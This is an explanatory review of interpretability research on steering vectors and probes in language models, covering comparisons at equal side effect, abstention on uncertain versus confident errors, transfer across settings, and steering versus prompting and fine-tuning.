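A stronger push usually has a larger effect and does more damage, so it is more informative to compare two directions at strengths that do equal damage than at the same strength. Suppose that, at the same strength, direction A has an effect of 2 and damage of 0.004, while B has an effect of 1.5 and damage of 0.001. For small pushes, damage grows roughly with the square of the strength, so doubling the push along B would give an effect of about 3 with damage of about 0.004. B is therefore the better direction, even though A has the larger effect when both are pushed equally hard.

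Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used such a comparison to test whether the direction that best detects a concept also steers it best. They measured the side effect on neutral sentences from Wikipedia as

K = average of Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p_T)

where p₀ and p_T are the next-token probabilities without and with steering. They compared all directions at a K of 0.001 to 0.003, depending on the model and concept. This is roughly what it takes to shift an even choice between two tokens to 53–47.

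The directions formed a continuous family,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance within the classes and I the identity matrix. With λ near 0, this is the direction used by the second classifier in the earnings-call experiment, which gives noisy entries less weight. As λ grows, the noise matters less and the direction approaches Δμ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, Δμ was (4, 2) and the variances were 1 and 4. Up to scale, λ = 0 gives (4, 0.5), λ = 2.5 gives (4, 1.1) and λ = 250 gives (4, 2.0).

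Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best probes had λ close to the average variance of an entry (2.5 in the example) and an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while Δμ reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best at λ between 10 and 316 times that variance, much closer to Δμ. They then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best probe was not the best steering direction, and steering favored directions closer to the difference of means. (In four of the 59, the near-best directions for the two purposes overlapped.)

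How well a probe's direction steers a model compared with the difference of means (Δμ) depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two had 27% to 56% more effect than Δμ. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering used the same texts, so Δμ is still a sensible default.

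The weak steering can be explained if the model's behavior responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. A probe direction with a cosine of 0.3 to Δμ would then have only 0.3 times the effect of an equal push along Δμ. It also causes fewer side effects, so one can push perhaps 1.4 times as hard, but the effect is still only 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 of what Δμ achieves. A calculation of this kind predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations at the main layer.

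K is measured only on the next token after neutral sentences, so two edits with the same K may damage a long answer by different amounts. Truthfulness was also measured as the gap between the scores of true and false answers, and this gap can widen without changing what the model writes.

The split was less clear for "unknown", the concept closest to a model's own uncertainty. Steering with the probe had 73% to 100% of the effect of steering with Δμ on uncertain errors. Across all questions, Llama was the only model that abstained less with the probe than with Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker steered this concept at only one layer per model.

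### Readable information that doesn't steer

In *AxBench*, too, methods that were good at detection weren't good at steering. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. The figures are averages over two layers in each of the two models.

| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
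| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the feature that best detects a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone may explain much of the detection.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers a way to predict which concepts can be steered and at which layers. The method applies the model's unembedding matrix to a middle layer and measures how often the right answer already ranks first. Across 24 pairs of concepts and five models, the highest share at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe at layer 15 recovered more than 70% of the answers in all five types of task, including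 arithmetic and geography, but the unembedding matrix recovered none, and steering at that layer had little or no effect.

Billa concludes that the information is present but not yet in a form that the model can use in its output. That may be right for some tasks, but the probe could also have learned some answers itself. It reached 100% on geography, although the model got only 60% of those questions right. Billa also measured the effect on a single next token, but a concept such as uncertainty can influence a text without making any particular word the most likely one.

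### Withdrawing uncertain and confident errors

Sadeghi and Becker also tested how steering towards "unknown" affects different kinds of error. The models answered 4,000 PopQA questions and were allowed to say "I don't know". Each model gave its most likely answer and five sampled ones. When none of the six was right, the researchers called the error *uncertain* if at most two of the samples repeated the wrong answer, and *confident* if at least four did.

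The table shows how much steering along Δμ raised abstention, in percentage points. The last column gives the result for a random direction with the same side effect.

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Right answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

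Steering clearly has more effect than a random push, but mostly on uncertain errors. The figures for confident errors matter most, because uncertain errors are easy to catch without steering. One can repeat the question to see whether the answer changes, or measure the entropy of the first answer token, which separated the two kinds of error better than the probe did. These checks miss confident errors because the model repeats them nearly every time, as it does well-known right answers.

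Confident errors were also more common than uncertain ones in Llama (259 against 180) and Gemma (576 against 328). In Llama, steering withdrew about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident ones, but also 63 right answers. Gemma lost only 5 right answers, but around 560 of its confident errors remained. The large change in Gemma's abstention in the earlier experiment doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

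How Sadeghi and Becker built the direction may explain part of this. Between 68% and 92% of the "unknown" examples were questions the model already abstained on, so Δμ mostly separates abstaining from answering correctly. They didn't try a direction built only from wrong answers, which might change more of the model's confident errors. A large improvement seems unlikely, because trained confidence closely follows a model's consistency on unfamiliar topics.

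Steering only the questions that the probe flags reduces the number of right answers lost to steering. In Llama, that number fell from 63 to 21, while 65% of the gain on uncertain errors remained. Selective steering can't help with confident errors that Δμ doesn't change.

### New prompts, languages and models

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behavior. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the added instructions. This is a problem because people mostly want steering to produce behavior that the model doesn't already show.

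A steering vector can keep its main effect in a new setting while its side effects grow. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English texts and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with difference-of-means vectors raised the concept rating by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. However, relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. Steering kept less than half of its overall gain in the other languages, while prompting kept all of its gain.

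Steering also transfers unevenly between reasons for abstaining. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered a model that answers questions about images, using sparse autoencoder features related to abstaining and answering. This balanced answering and abstaining better than rejecting answers by an uncertainty score did, most clearly when the question didn't fit the image. It helped less when the right option was missing from the list. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no universal signal governs abstention. *FineSteer* (2026) similarly found that one fixed vector reduces made-up answers less than vectors computed for each question do.

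A steering method that works in one model may fail in another. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, applied the difference of means to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It cut toxic language by 75% to 82% in all three. It cut sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by 27% in one model and 8% in another, but increased it by 2% in Llama. Their own more selective method did much better than the difference of means in the first two models and slightly worse in Llama.

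Steering directions may be more consistent in larger models. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built steering vectors from four cues. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, but the vectors did not agree consistently in smaller models.

Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance above chance, and the differences of means kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. For "unknown", the probes kept 89% to 96% and the differences of means kept 30% to 79%. Uncertainty directions may therefore be easier to transfer to a new model for measurement than for steering, although some of the loss may come from the map.

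### What a working vector shows about the model

If adding a vector makes a model write gloomier text, that does not prove that the model represents gloom along that line. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample, a single trained vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is to write with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward a different task, but their sum steered toward a third, unrelated task.

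An experimenter who tried only the strength that produces negative sentiment would report a sentiment direction, but at another strength the same vector would look like a direction for something else. If we took each successful edit as evidence that the model represents the concept along this line, we would reach four incompatible conclusions about the same line. A successful edit shows that the later layers turn this particular change, at this strength, into the behavior, but it doesn't show that half the change means half as much of the concept.

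One objection to Hewitt's vectors is that they are artificial. A vector in a large model has thousands of adjustable entries, and training can search for values that produce almost any behavior. A difference of means is calculated from the activations alone, without such a search. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on "natural" directions should define the term.

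The reply is fair, but the objection still has some force. Hewitt shows that the inference can fail, but not that it usually does for vectors like Wang and colleagues'. Their direction also predicted the labels of new statements, which a vector trained only to change the output might not do. Hewitt grants that linear probes and additive steering often work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. Someone who only wants a model to hedge more doesn't need to know what a vector represents if it reliably has that effect.

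Other results also count against treating a steering vector as the direction that represents a concept. Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to build vectors for the same behaviors. The vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. At the low end, nearly perpendicular vectors had similar effects, so neither can be the only direction for the behavior. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature matching the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the descriptions of such features are often poor.

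### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest way to make a model express more uncertainty is to ask it to. In *AxBench*, prompting had an average steering score of 0.894, compared with 0.239 for the difference of means. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. A method that learns to edit the activations using a single direction scored 0.543, and one that uses several directions scored 0.741.

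Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason by measuring what a prompt does to the activations. They subtracted the activations without the steering prompt from those with it, for the same response. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore sets the strength separately at each token:

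h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · d

Training sets w, b and d so that the edit imitates successful prompting. If w·h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the edit adds 2αd at the first token and nothing at the second. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on *AxBench*.

Yang and colleagues included this method in their comparison and measured a wider range of side effects, including those on mathematics, knowledge, social bias and resistance to misuse. In Gemma-2-2B, it increased expression of the target concept by 1.31 points, compared with 0.96 for prompting, but it also reduced relevance by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. In the two models they tested, any activation-editing method that had a stronger effect than prompting also had larger side effects overall. That result depends on giving eleven kinds of side effect equal weight, so a user who cares about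 only one of them might choose differently.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a trained edit, called a "shift adapter", later did nearly as well as fine-tuning with LoRA on the *AxBench* concepts, scoring 0.867 to LoRA's 0.914. LoRA scored much higher than in the original study, probably because the training differed, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

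None of these comparisons tests uncertainty specifically. Many of the *AxBench* concepts are topics such as programming, which are easy to name in a prompt, so prompting has an obvious advantage there. It probably has one for hedging too. Steering's main advantage is that users can adjust its strength continuously, though they still have to find out what each setting does.

### Checks for a steering claim

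*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a forum post, recommends that researchers report the loss in performance and show examples where steering fails. For a claim about uncertainty, the evidence above suggests these checks:

- Steer along random directions and along rival ones. For described uncertainty, the rivals should include bad news and the word HIGH. For the model's own uncertainty, they should include a general tendency to abstain.
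- Compare the directions at equal side effect, measured on neutral text and preferably also on the task itself. Use several strengths on both sides of zero and report any reversals.
- Report the result for each input, including the share that moved the wrong way. If the aim is to prevent errors, give separate figures for confident errors, uncertain errors and right answers.
- Repeat the test with new prompts and in at least one other model, and include a plain instruction as a competitor.
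- Let the model write freely, and score the hedging separately from the claims.
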